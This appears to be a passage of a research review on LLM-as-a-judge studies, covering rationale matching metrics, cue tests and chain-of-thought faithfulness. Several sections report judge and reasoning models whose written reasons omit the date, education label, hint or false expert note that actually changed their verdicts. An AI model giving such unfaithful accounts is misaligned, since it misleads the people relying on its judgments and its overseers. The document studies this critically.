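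These habits include writing style, such as a tendency to write long explanations or use words like "might", but they probably aren't limited to it. When Chen and colleagues removed everything in the embeddings that 20 such features could predict with a linear model, the classifier still recognized 98% of groups. Hong and colleagues also found that the VariErr annotators gave different kinds of reasons. One annotator based 44% of explanations on what the text didn't mention and 14% on inferences from general knowledge, while another based 30% on such inferences.

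Chen and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, to imitate the annotators. They did this by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. One version had a single adapter for all four annotators, with a label indicating which one to imitate. Another had a separate adapter for each annotator.

A third version started from the separate adapters and was trained to prefer the target annotator's answer over another annotator's answer to the same item. For VariErr, the two answers always had the same label, so the model had to learn from differences between the explanations. This is similar to the equal-score control that would help with the business study.

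The table gives the results for VariErr, along with those for a much larger model that received 50 examples and a written profile of the annotator but no extra training. "Recognizability" is the average probability that a classifier gave the correct annotator after seeing a group of 20 outputs. For the last column, another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, saw one output and tried to pick the correct annotator's answer from the four human ones.

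| Model and method | Correct label | Recognizability | Correct annotator picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shared adapter | 63.2% | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, separate adapters | 63.7% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, separate adapters with preference training | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, shared adapter | 57.5% | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, separate adapters | 51.2% | 90.9% | 28.2% |
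| Llama-3.2-3B, separate adapters with preference training | 51.2% | 92.4% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, examples and profile | 65.5% | 54.2% | 28.3% |

Sounding more like an annotator did not reliably make a model agree with that annotator more often. Compared with a shared adapter, separate adapters made Qwen3-4B's outputs far more recognizable but barely changed how often its labels were right. With Llama, they made the outputs much more recognizable but the labels less accurate, perhaps because the shared adapter had about four times as much training data. The large model had the most accurate labels, but its outputs were much less recognizable than those of the small models with separate adapters.

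On the question-pair dataset, by contrast, separate adapters raised both Llama's recognizability, from 31% to 96%, and its share of exactly correct scores, from 38.5% to 45%. However, the classifier saw the scores as well as the explanations, and the annotators had very different scoring habits. One gave low scores 59% of the time, while another gave high scores 79% of the time. A model that learned only these habits would become both more accurate and more recognizable, even if its explanations were no closer to the annotator's.

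People's reasons also depend on the evidence they see. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five annotators judged each statement twice, once against a text and once against an image. A researcher compared each annotator's explanations for 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed between text and image. Annotators kept the label and gave a similar reason in 234 cases, but kept the label and changed the reason in another 157. A judge that had learned an annotator's usual reasons from texts could therefore predict the right label for an image and still give the wrong reason.

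Chen and colleagues' data include too few annotators to show whether the 0.31 from the business study would hold for reasons that people wrote themselves. Four annotators make only six pairs, and a correlation across six pairs would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

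## Counting how many of a human's reasons a judge finds

Suppose a teacher gives four reasons for preferring one answer to another, and a model judge gives three of the same reasons in different words and adds two of its own. Reporting that the judge found three of the four reasons is more informative than reporting a cosine similarity. Several studies from 2026 count reasons in roughly this way. They also tested more judges than the grading studies did, so they are better suited to testing whether judges with more human-like reasons give more human-like verdicts.

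### Turning a human's reasons into a checklist

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces MetaJudge, a method that uses HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compared two responses to a prompt and explained which was better. The researchers took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technology, and languages other than English. GPT-5 turned the comments on each comparison into a checklist of separate points, merging duplicates and deleting vague remarks such as "Response 2 is better". The researchers told it to keep only criticisms, so praise for a response doesn't count. The final checklists have three to seven points, and 4.37 on average.

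The judge lists its own reasons, starting with the most important, and then gives its verdict. Another model scores how fully each of the judge's reasons makes each of the human's points, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A reason scores zero if it is too vague to locate the problem or takes the opposite view.

Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point, which stops a judge from scoring well with a single broad complaint. Suppose a teacher makes two points about the coastal-town answer: the equator claim is false, and the pupil never explains why the sea cools slowly. The judge gives these reasons:

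| Judge's reason | Score on the equator point | Score on the cooling point |
|---|---|---|
| "Gets latitude wrong and doesn't fully explain the cooling" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "The remark about the equator is wrong" | 1 | 0 |

Matching the reasons to the points in the order listed gives 0.75 + 0 = 0.75. Swapping them gives 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. MetaJudge uses the best matching, so the judge gets 1.75 out of 2, or 0.875. The average over all comparisons is called Rationale Consistency:

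RC = (1/N) Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

N is the number of comparisons, Sₖ is the score of the best matching for comparison k, and Hₖ is the number of human points. Despite its name, the metric measures coverage. It doesn't test whether the judge's reasons support the judge's own verdict.

One comparison shows why the researchers wanted such a measure. A user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a limit of 100, which the evaluators took to mean characters. The humans and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, all preferred response B.

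| Human's point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name Tips | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear layout and its heading, which announces that the advertisements are under 100 characters. It didn't say whether that was true. o3 did say that A broke the limit and B kept to it. The two models therefore gave the same verdict but scored 0 out of 4 and 3 out of 4 for their reasons.

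*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls cases like o3-mini's "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. In the paper, it means only that a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The study offers no evidence that any judge was hiding anything.

### Results for 19 models

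The researchers tested 19 models and found that those with more accurate verdicts generally had higher Rationale Consistency, with clear exceptions. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but found noticeably fewer of the points humans made. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on Rationale Consistency.

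The measure itself produces some of the positive relation. The checklists contain only criticisms, many of them aimed at the losing response, so a judge that prefers that response will tend to miss them. In another comparison, for example, a user insisted that one of Margaret Thatcher's ministers had admitted to being hypnotized by her. The human evaluators criticized response A for speculating that a minister had called himself "mesmerized" and for digressing about metaphors. DeepSeek-R1 preferred A, praised its explanation of the metaphor, and scored 0 out of 3.

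If a judge is right on a share a of comparisons, and its average coverage is c₁ when it is right and c₀ when it is wrong, then:

RC = a·c₁ + (1 − a)·c₀

With c₁ = 0.4 and c₀ = 0.2, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% raises Rationale Consistency from 0.32 to 0.36, even though the judge's reasons are no better either in the comparisons it gets right or in those it gets wrong. A difference in accuracy can't explain the gap between o3 and o3-mini, because their accuracy was similar.

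The scores barely changed when the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 instead of a Qwen model to do the matching (R² = 0.983). The ranking of judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). These checks show that the measure is stable, but the two matching models could still make the same mistakes.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) checks a simpler task more directly. A model decided whether a judge's reason agreed with a human's, and trained raters did the same for 300 pairs of reasons. The model matched the raters 98.6% of the time. However, the judge and the human had both given a "fail" in all 300 cases. If their reasons also nearly always agreed, a model that answered "agree" every time would have done well too.

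### How often are right verdicts based on different reasons?

*R-Align* avoids the built-in link with accuracy by looking only at right verdicts. It measures "spurious correctness", the share of right verdicts for which the judge's rationale misses the main reasons in a reference rationale. In the paper's example, a user froze during a presentation, and the judge picks the right response because it has bullet points, while the reference rationale is based on its greater empathy.

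For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro wrote each reference by combining several human evaluators' comments. It also checked whether each judge's rationale matched the reference. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
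| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

RRM-32B and RM-R1-Qwen-32B, two models trained specifically to judge, have almost the same accuracy, but RRM-32B's reasons are mismatched nearly twice as often, a difference that comparing verdicts alone would miss.

Even so, the more accurate judges usually had better-matched reasons. Across the 14 existing models tested, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of right verdicts with matching reasons is 0.75, calculated from the paper's published figures because the paper doesn't report it. Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage because it wrote the references and graded the matches, but leaving it out only lowers the correlation to 0.73. This is some of the best evidence that the pattern holds across judges, though again, more capable models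 may simply do better on both measures.

*R-Align* and MetaJudge both used HelpSteer3, but their results for the best judges seem to conflict. In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro's reasons matched the reference for 94% of its correct verdicts, while in MetaJudge no model found much more than 40% of the human points. The most likely explanation is that *R-Align* measures whether the judge found the reasons that decided the comparison, while MetaJudge measures how many of all the listed criticisms it found. A judge could easily find the decisive fault and miss three minor ones, and so score well on the first measure but poorly on the second.

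### Twelve judges in seven languages

Mikhailov and colleagues collected reasons for each criterion separately. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed, and explained each choice in two or three sentences. This produced 11,025 human verdicts with rationales.

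Twelve judges did the same task, either covering all five criteria in one answer or taking them one at a time. The table gives average scores out of 100 for their rationales for right and wrong verdicts, where "right" means matching the annotator's verdict. The last three rows use an entailment model and leave out Yoruba, which the model handled badly.

| Measure | All criteria together: right | All criteria together: wrong | One at a time: right | One at a time: wrong |
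|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording (chrF++) | 26.6 | 25.0 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| Coverage of the human's reasons | 35.9 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 23.1 |
| Support from the human's rationale | 32.1 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 6.4 |
| Contradiction of the human's rationale | 7.1 | 12.9 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

The judge's coverage of the human's reasons is over 1.6 times as high when its verdict is right as when it is wrong, while the amount of wording they share hardly differs. This is much clearer evidence of an item-level pattern than Hua and colleagues found in 30 emails.

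Part of the gap probably comes from the verdicts, since coverage also counts sentences that state them, such as "Response A is the best overall". Ties have a similar effect. Annotators called almost all the safety comparisons ties, and one typical explanation reads, "Both Response A and Response B are not harmful." A judge that also chooses a tie will probably write something that implies the same thing, but one that considers B less safe probably won't, even if it has read both responses just as carefully.

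The judges' rationales for wrong verdicts were no less coherent than those for right ones. Human readers correctly inferred the judge's verdict from 85% of the rationales for right verdicts and 87% of those for wrong ones. They noticed reasoning that contradicted the rationale's own conclusion in fewer than 2% of all the judge rationales they read. How well a rationale supports its verdict is therefore almost no evidence of whether the verdict is right.

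### Do judges that cover more reasons agree more with humans?

Mikhailov and colleagues published accuracy and rationale measures for each judge, but not the correlations between the two. Accuracy here is macro-F1, the average of separate F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie". A judge that always answered "tie" would average only 21.3 out of 100 over the five criteria, but on safety, where ties are very common, it would score 39.4, higher than eight of the twelve judges.

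| Judge | Macro-F1 | chrF++ | Cosine | Coverage | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 28.5 | 61.5 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 23.6 | 57.0 | 30.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.5 | 24.5 | 53.9 | 30.0 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.2 | 26.5 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.3 | 29.0 | 60.9 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.6 | 28.6 | 58.9 | 32.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7 | 26.5 | 57.1 | 25.4 | 8.7 |
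| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.6 | 27.4 | 59.6 | 29.7 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.8 | 27.3 | 57.4 | 28.4 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 | 25.5 | 56.1 | 22.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2 | 25.9 | 54.9 | 25.1 | 8.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 25.0 | 53.5 | 29.9 | 9.6 |

Only 63% to 74% of the last three judges' verdicts were valid, and each invalid verdict counted as an error. Their low accuracy therefore partly reflects trouble following the format. The next table gives the rank correlation between macro-F1 and each measure, with and without these three judges, calculated from the published figures.

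| Measure | All 12 judges | Without the last three |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording (chrF++) | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Coverage | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Contradiction | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Self-consistency | 0.78 | 0.48 |

Coverage tracks accuracy better than shared wording or cosine similarity does, with or without the three weak judges. Shared wording does poorly partly because of length. GPT-5 has the second-highest accuracy but the lowest chrF++, because its rationales averaged only 23 words when it assessed all criteria together, and chrF++ penalizes a text for leaving out parts of the reference. When GPT-5 assessed the criteria one at a time, its rationales averaged 38 words and its chrF++ rose from 20.0 to 27.2. Length may also increase coverage. Phi-4-mini is the least accurate judge but covers about as much as Qwen3-32B, and its rationales averaged 134 words when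 it assessed the criteria one at a time.

Twelve judges are too few for a precise estimate. The approximate 95% interval is 0.25 to 0.92 for the coverage correlation of 0.72, and −0.11 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.60 among nine judges. Both intervals treat the judges as independent, although several come from the same developers. The accuracy figures come from judges giving verdicts without rationales, so each correlation compares results from two slightly different tasks.

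As with MetaJudge, accuracy can raise coverage. The least accurate judge matched 26% of human verdicts and the most accurate matched 69%. If both had average coverage on their right verdicts and average coverage on their wrong ones, their overall coverage would differ by about 6 points. The actual range across the judges is 17 points, so this effect explains only part of it.

The other two rows are a reason not to read much into the coverage result. Across all 12 judges, self-consistency is more closely related to accuracy than coverage is, even though it doesn't involve the human's rationale. We would expect this if capable models did better on almost any measure of a good rationale.

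A judge's rationale contradicts the human's more often when its verdict is wrong, but among the nine stronger judges, the more accurate ones contradict the human *more*. Perhaps they make more specific claims, which the entailment model can more easily mark as contradictions than a remark like "both responses are clear". Contradiction can therefore be a sensible warning sign for a single verdict, but someone who chose among these judges by low contradiction would tend to pick the less accurate ones.

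### Checking reasons against a known error

All these measures treat the human's reasons as the standard, and humans can miss things. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, instead used pairs of answers for which they already knew the most important difference. They took 2,092 questions with known answers from medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer by adding one error:

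- a made-up fact
- a reversed logical relationship
- an overclaim, such as turning "usually" into "always"
- the omission of an essential condition

Seven judges chose the better answer and explained why. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked the rationales for 100 of each judge's correct verdicts to see whether they identified the error GPT-4o had planted. Generic comments such as "Answer A is more accurate" didn't count, nor did pointing out a different error.

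The rationales identified the planted error in 622 of 700 cases, or 89%. A person reviewed all 78 rejected rationales and 42 of the accepted ones, and overturned ten of the rejections and none of the acceptances. The reviewer could see the model's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely. The 89% is a far better result than MetaJudge's 0.4, but the task was much easier because the judge had to find one definite mistake, whereas an essay or an advertisement can have many strengths and weaknesses.

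Across the seven judges, overall accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the share of rationales that identified the error, but with so few judges, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.96. The relation depended on the type of error. Judges that identified the planted error more often tended to be worse at choosing the right answer when the error was an omission, with a rank correlation of −0.56.

Li and colleagues also looked at 245 harder questions that at least one judge had got wrong. GPT-4o mini identified the error in 75% of its rationales for right verdicts, which looks close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 86%. But GPT-4o mini was right on only about 27% of these questions, compared with 90% for Claude. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of questions for which each judge had both the right verdict and the right reason:

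| Judge | Right verdict | Right reason, if the verdict is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 75.0% | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 85.7% | 76.9% |

Most of the difference in the last column comes from the verdicts. The figures for reasons are very imprecise. For GPT-4o mini, the 95% interval is 25% to 100%, which is what three successes in four rationales would give.

Planting errors solves the problem of incomplete human reasons only where there is a definite mistake to find. It also tests whether a judge finds real faults, rather than whether it agrees with a human evaluator. If a judge spots a made-up drug interaction, we still don't know whether a particular doctor would have noticed it, or how many marks that doctor would have taken off.

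### What if the human left out good reasons?

Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that people can justify the same preference in many valid ways and that their annotators, who each wrote only two or three sentences per criterion, may have left out good reasons. MetaJudge discards praise, so a judge gets no credit for identifying what the better response did well.

A coverage score of 0.4 needn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasoning is wrong. Suppose there are 12 valid criticisms of a pair of responses. A human mentions some of them, and a judge lists five chosen at random. Each of the human's points then has a 5 in 12 chance of being on the judge's list, so the judge's expected coverage is 0.42. That is about what the best models scored on MetaJudge, even though everything this judge wrote is correct. Real evaluators don't choose reasons at random, however, and two good evaluators should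 both tend to mention the most serious faults.

It would be useful to compare the judge's score with the score another human would get. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* doesn't report a human score, but its Thatcher example gives some indication. The three-point checklist combines comments from three evaluators. In the comments printed in the paper, one evaluator raises only the unsupported "mesmerized" claim, and another raises that claim and the irrelevant discussion of metaphors. They would score about 1 out of 3 and 2 out of 3, while GPT-5 scored 3 out of 3.

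Researchers could calculate this baseline properly by building each checklist from two evaluators' comments and scoring the third evaluator against it, along with the judges. If the third evaluator also averaged 0.4, the best models' reasons would already be as similar to a human's as another human's are. Xie and colleagues found something close to this for their analyses of group discussions.

The objection has less force when comparing judges, because every judge is compared against the same incomplete lists. If the humans left out a valid criticism, neither o3 nor o3-mini can get credit for it. The gap between them could still be misleading if o3-mini tended to find valid faults that people rarely mention. Its reasons in the advertising example don't suggest this, since it accepted a heading as evidence of length and praised the emoji. To settle the question, experts would have to check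 which of the judge's unmatched reasons are valid.

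## Whether written reasons report what moved the verdict

A model judge can give every reason a human gave and still have reached its verdict because of something else. Comparing the two rationales can't reveal this if neither mentions the real influence. A better test is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes.

### How a cue test works

A cue is a piece of information that is irrelevant to quality, such as a label about who wrote a text. A typical test has four steps:

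1. Pick two texts, such as two answers to the same question.
2. Add the labels "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950)". Ask the judge to choose the better response and say why.
3. Swap the labels, leave the texts alone, and ask again.
4. Count the verdicts that changed, and check whether the reasons mention the dates.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons, and both praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

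*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows some of the results. "Shift" is how much more often, in percentage points, the judge chose the first text when it had the first label named in the row.

| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
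|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black or white | Answers | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white | Answers | −3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Male or female | Answers | 2 | 0% |

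Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was larger for stories (23 points) than for answers (18 points), but the reasons mentioned the labels less often there (2% against 10%). GPT-4o's results for dates are identical in the two papers, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first.

Both papers define the shift as the share of verdicts that change, but they calculate a net difference, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. For GPT-4o and the dates, at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, and as many as 86 could have, if 58 moved towards the newer answer and 28 towards the older one. The tiny shifts for gender therefore don't prove that the labels had no effect on individual verdicts.

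### What the mention rates show

Marioriyad and colleagues average the mention rate over all the reasons, including those for pairs whose verdict never changed, which makes Qwen's 57% hard to interpret. Qwen wrote 200 reasons about these answers, and 114 mentioned the date. If the labels changed the verdict on 32 pairs, those pairs account for 64 of the reasons, and anywhere from none to all of those 64 could have mentioned the date.

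However, averaging can't explain the zeros. If GPT-4o never mentioned the date, it didn't mention it in the cases where the date changed its verdict. Averaging also can't explain how rarely Qwen mentioned education when choosing between stories by "educated" and "uneducated" authors. At least 74 verdicts changed, which means at least 148 reasons, but only 26 reasons mentioned education. Even if all 26 came from pairs where the verdict changed, they would make up at most 18% of the reasons for those pairs.

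The ethnicity results show the opposite problem. Qwen mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between answers, though the labels barely shifted its choices overall. A mention alone therefore does not show that a label influenced the verdict.

The prompt also makes the judge less likely to mention the label. The judge has to choose first, so the written reason can't have influenced the choice, and then give "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A judge could fully answer that by describing the response's merits, even if the label had settled the choice. Asking what influenced the choice might get a different answer.

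Some labels might also be reasonable evidence. A scientific answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and a judge that can't check the facts might sensibly prefer the newer one. If the judge does so because of the date, a faithful rationale would say so.

### Do newer judges behave in the same way?

The judges in these two studies are old by late 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five newer ones: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Lukassen and colleagues also improved the test by sending each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of questions when given the same prompt again, so counting changed verdicts alone would have overstated the effect of the cues.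 They subtracted these chance changes and called a judge biased if the remaining rate of change was clearly above five percentage points.

By this standard, none of the newer judges was biased by answer order, the names of famous models, or a claim that most people preferred one answer. Swapping the order changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o.

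Other cues still changed verdicts, including rewriting an answer in an emotional tone and adding a made-up citation to the better answer. All five newer judges were also biased against the better answer when it contained padding. Averaged over the tests, the effect of the cues was 8.6 to 11.3 points for the newer judges and 8.7 for GPT-4o, so the newer judges weren't less sensitive overall, but they reacted to different cues.

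These judges explained themselves before giving a verdict, so their explanations could have influenced it. Lukassen and colleagues don't report whether the explanations mentioned the cues. They also ran the same tests on eight models that return only a probability for each answer. Largely the same prompts changed these models' verdicts and the newer judges' verdicts, with a correlation of 0.95. This suggests that a cue's effect depends heavily on the prompt, whether or not the judge writes an explanation.

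A cue can also bring a judge's verdict much closer to changing without changing it, and a count of changed verdicts misses this influence. Among the models without explanations, four of the cues moved the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same.

### Judges that can check the evidence

A judge that can investigate for itself might rely less on cues. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added a false note saying an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the verdict the judge gave without the note. The totals and percentages in the second column come from adding up the study's published counts.

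| Judge | Correct verdicts that the note reversed | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy if the note is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Even a hesitant note ("I only skimmed this quickly, but I think" the agent might have failed) led the judges to reverse 8% of their correct verdicts.

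Brown and colleagues then had three models compare each judge's work with and without the note. They attributed 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's to what they call over-trust. In these cases, the judge investigated about as well as before and reached the same conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note. The other reversals came from made-up evidence or a shallower search.

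The categories describe how the judges went wrong, not whether their final reasons mentioned the note. Some reasons in the published examples mention it and others don't. In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there but failed the agent anyway, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The judge seems to have honestly reported why it reached this wrong verdict.

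In another case, an agent answered a research question about films and named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without giving its URL. Without the note, the judge wrote that the footnote "implies the URL" and passed the answer. With the note, it wrote that the agent "merely describes the page without linking it" and failed the answer. It failed the answer in all three runs with the note and in none of the three without it. The written reason mentions only the footnote and another questionable link, so a reader would think the judge was strict about references.

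A third example falls between these two. While checking a text-editing task, a judge wrote in its working notes that the pre-screener had "likely flagged" two trivial commands. It lowered its score from 100 to 88. In its printed final reason, it criticized those commands but did not mention the pre-screener.

### Influences that appear in the thinking but not in the answer

Before testing judges, researchers found in other tasks that models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They counted only answers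 that a hint had changed, which avoids the averaging problem in the tests on judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated this test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some reasoning models disclose these influences most of the time. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

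A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hints' influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. The difference could also arise because final answers are shorter and the question didn't ask about hints. A model judge's rationale, which people compare with a human's, is usually part of the final answer, so in either case it might leave out a cue that appears in the judge's thinking, as in the text-editing example.

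Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, looked for something more specific than a mention. They gave 15 open-weight reasoning models information about a person's preferences, such as whether the person was liberal or conservative. They then measured how often the thinking stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. The share of all answers that followed the preference without saying so is:

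unstated = followed × (1 − stated)

"Followed" is the share of answers that matched the preference, and "stated" is the share of those answers whose thinking stated the decision. If half of the answers match the preference and 60% of those state the decision in their thinking, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) match the preference without stating the decision.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, such as a search of someone's emails, than when it was in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they read a summary. If judges behave similarly, a reviewer's comment among other text in a file might be less likely to appear in a judge's reasoning than the same comment in its instructions. Between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the preference, but some of them might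 have taken that side anyway, so an answer that doesn't state the decision wasn't necessarily influenced by the preference.

How easily a model is misled and how often it mentions the misleading content can also vary separately. In 3,000 maths trials, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that misleading content changed GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4's correct answers at almost the same rate, but the two models differed substantially in how often their reasoning referred to it.

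AI developers still have no standard way to report whether their models' reasoning is faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish some tests of this but use different methods, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

### When the reasons change but the verdict doesn't

A cue can also change the explanation and leave the verdict alone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models compare pairs of summaries and explain their choices under five conditions:

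| Condition | Labels the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| True | Correct labels for a language model's summary and a traditional program's |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Badges that look credible but say nothing about quality |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels first, then the correct ones |

Most of the experiments used two paraphrases by the same language model, so the two were about equally good. Two people each checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The next table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose the first summary when it gave its verdict directly.

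| Judge | Blind | True | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels changed the judges' choices, but Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary every time, whether the labels were correct or swapped. If they had preferred whichever summary was labelled "language model", swapping the labels should have reversed their choices. Perhaps any label made them favour the first summary, or perhaps the experiment didn't swap the labels as described. In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts once they saw the correct labels.

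To measure changes in the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases where the verdict stayed the same as in the blind condition. They then calculated the "drift" between the embeddings of the two explanations:

drift = (1 − cosine) / 2

Identical explanations have a drift of 0. The study reports drifts of about 0.75 to 0.81 when it added labels and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations without changing their verdicts.

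These figures are hard to believe. A drift of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, meaning the two vectors point in largely opposite directions. Even the least similar explanations in Andersson and Wang's study of software tasks had a cosine of 0.609, which would be a drift of only 0.20. Tapwal and colleagues may have calculated the label results differently from the formula they give.

Their results for changes in style are more plausible. They padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident, without changing its facts. The table gives the ranges across the five judges.

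| Result | Padding | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that moved towards the altered summary | 4–11% | 4–11% |
| Drift when the verdict stayed the same | 0.14–0.18 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Cosine implied by that drift | 0.64–0.72 | 0.64–0.74 |
| Explanations that echoed the cue | 30–55% | 48–67% |

The explanations therefore changed noticeably even though the verdicts didn't. Some of this is to be expected, because the summaries themselves had changed. Small changes to a prompt can also alter a model's wording for no interesting reason, and without a comparison with some harmless edit, we can't tell how much of the drift is due to the cue. (A protocol that makes the judge record its evidence before choosing reduced the drift to between 0.08 and 0.11.)

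The last row may matter more for comparing judges with humans. Tapwal and colleagues suspected that judges would describe padding as "detail" and confidence as "precision". A judge could then write "more detailed" and match a teacher's comment exactly, even though the teacher was praising extra information and the judge was responding to repetition.

### Testing the reasons a judge does give

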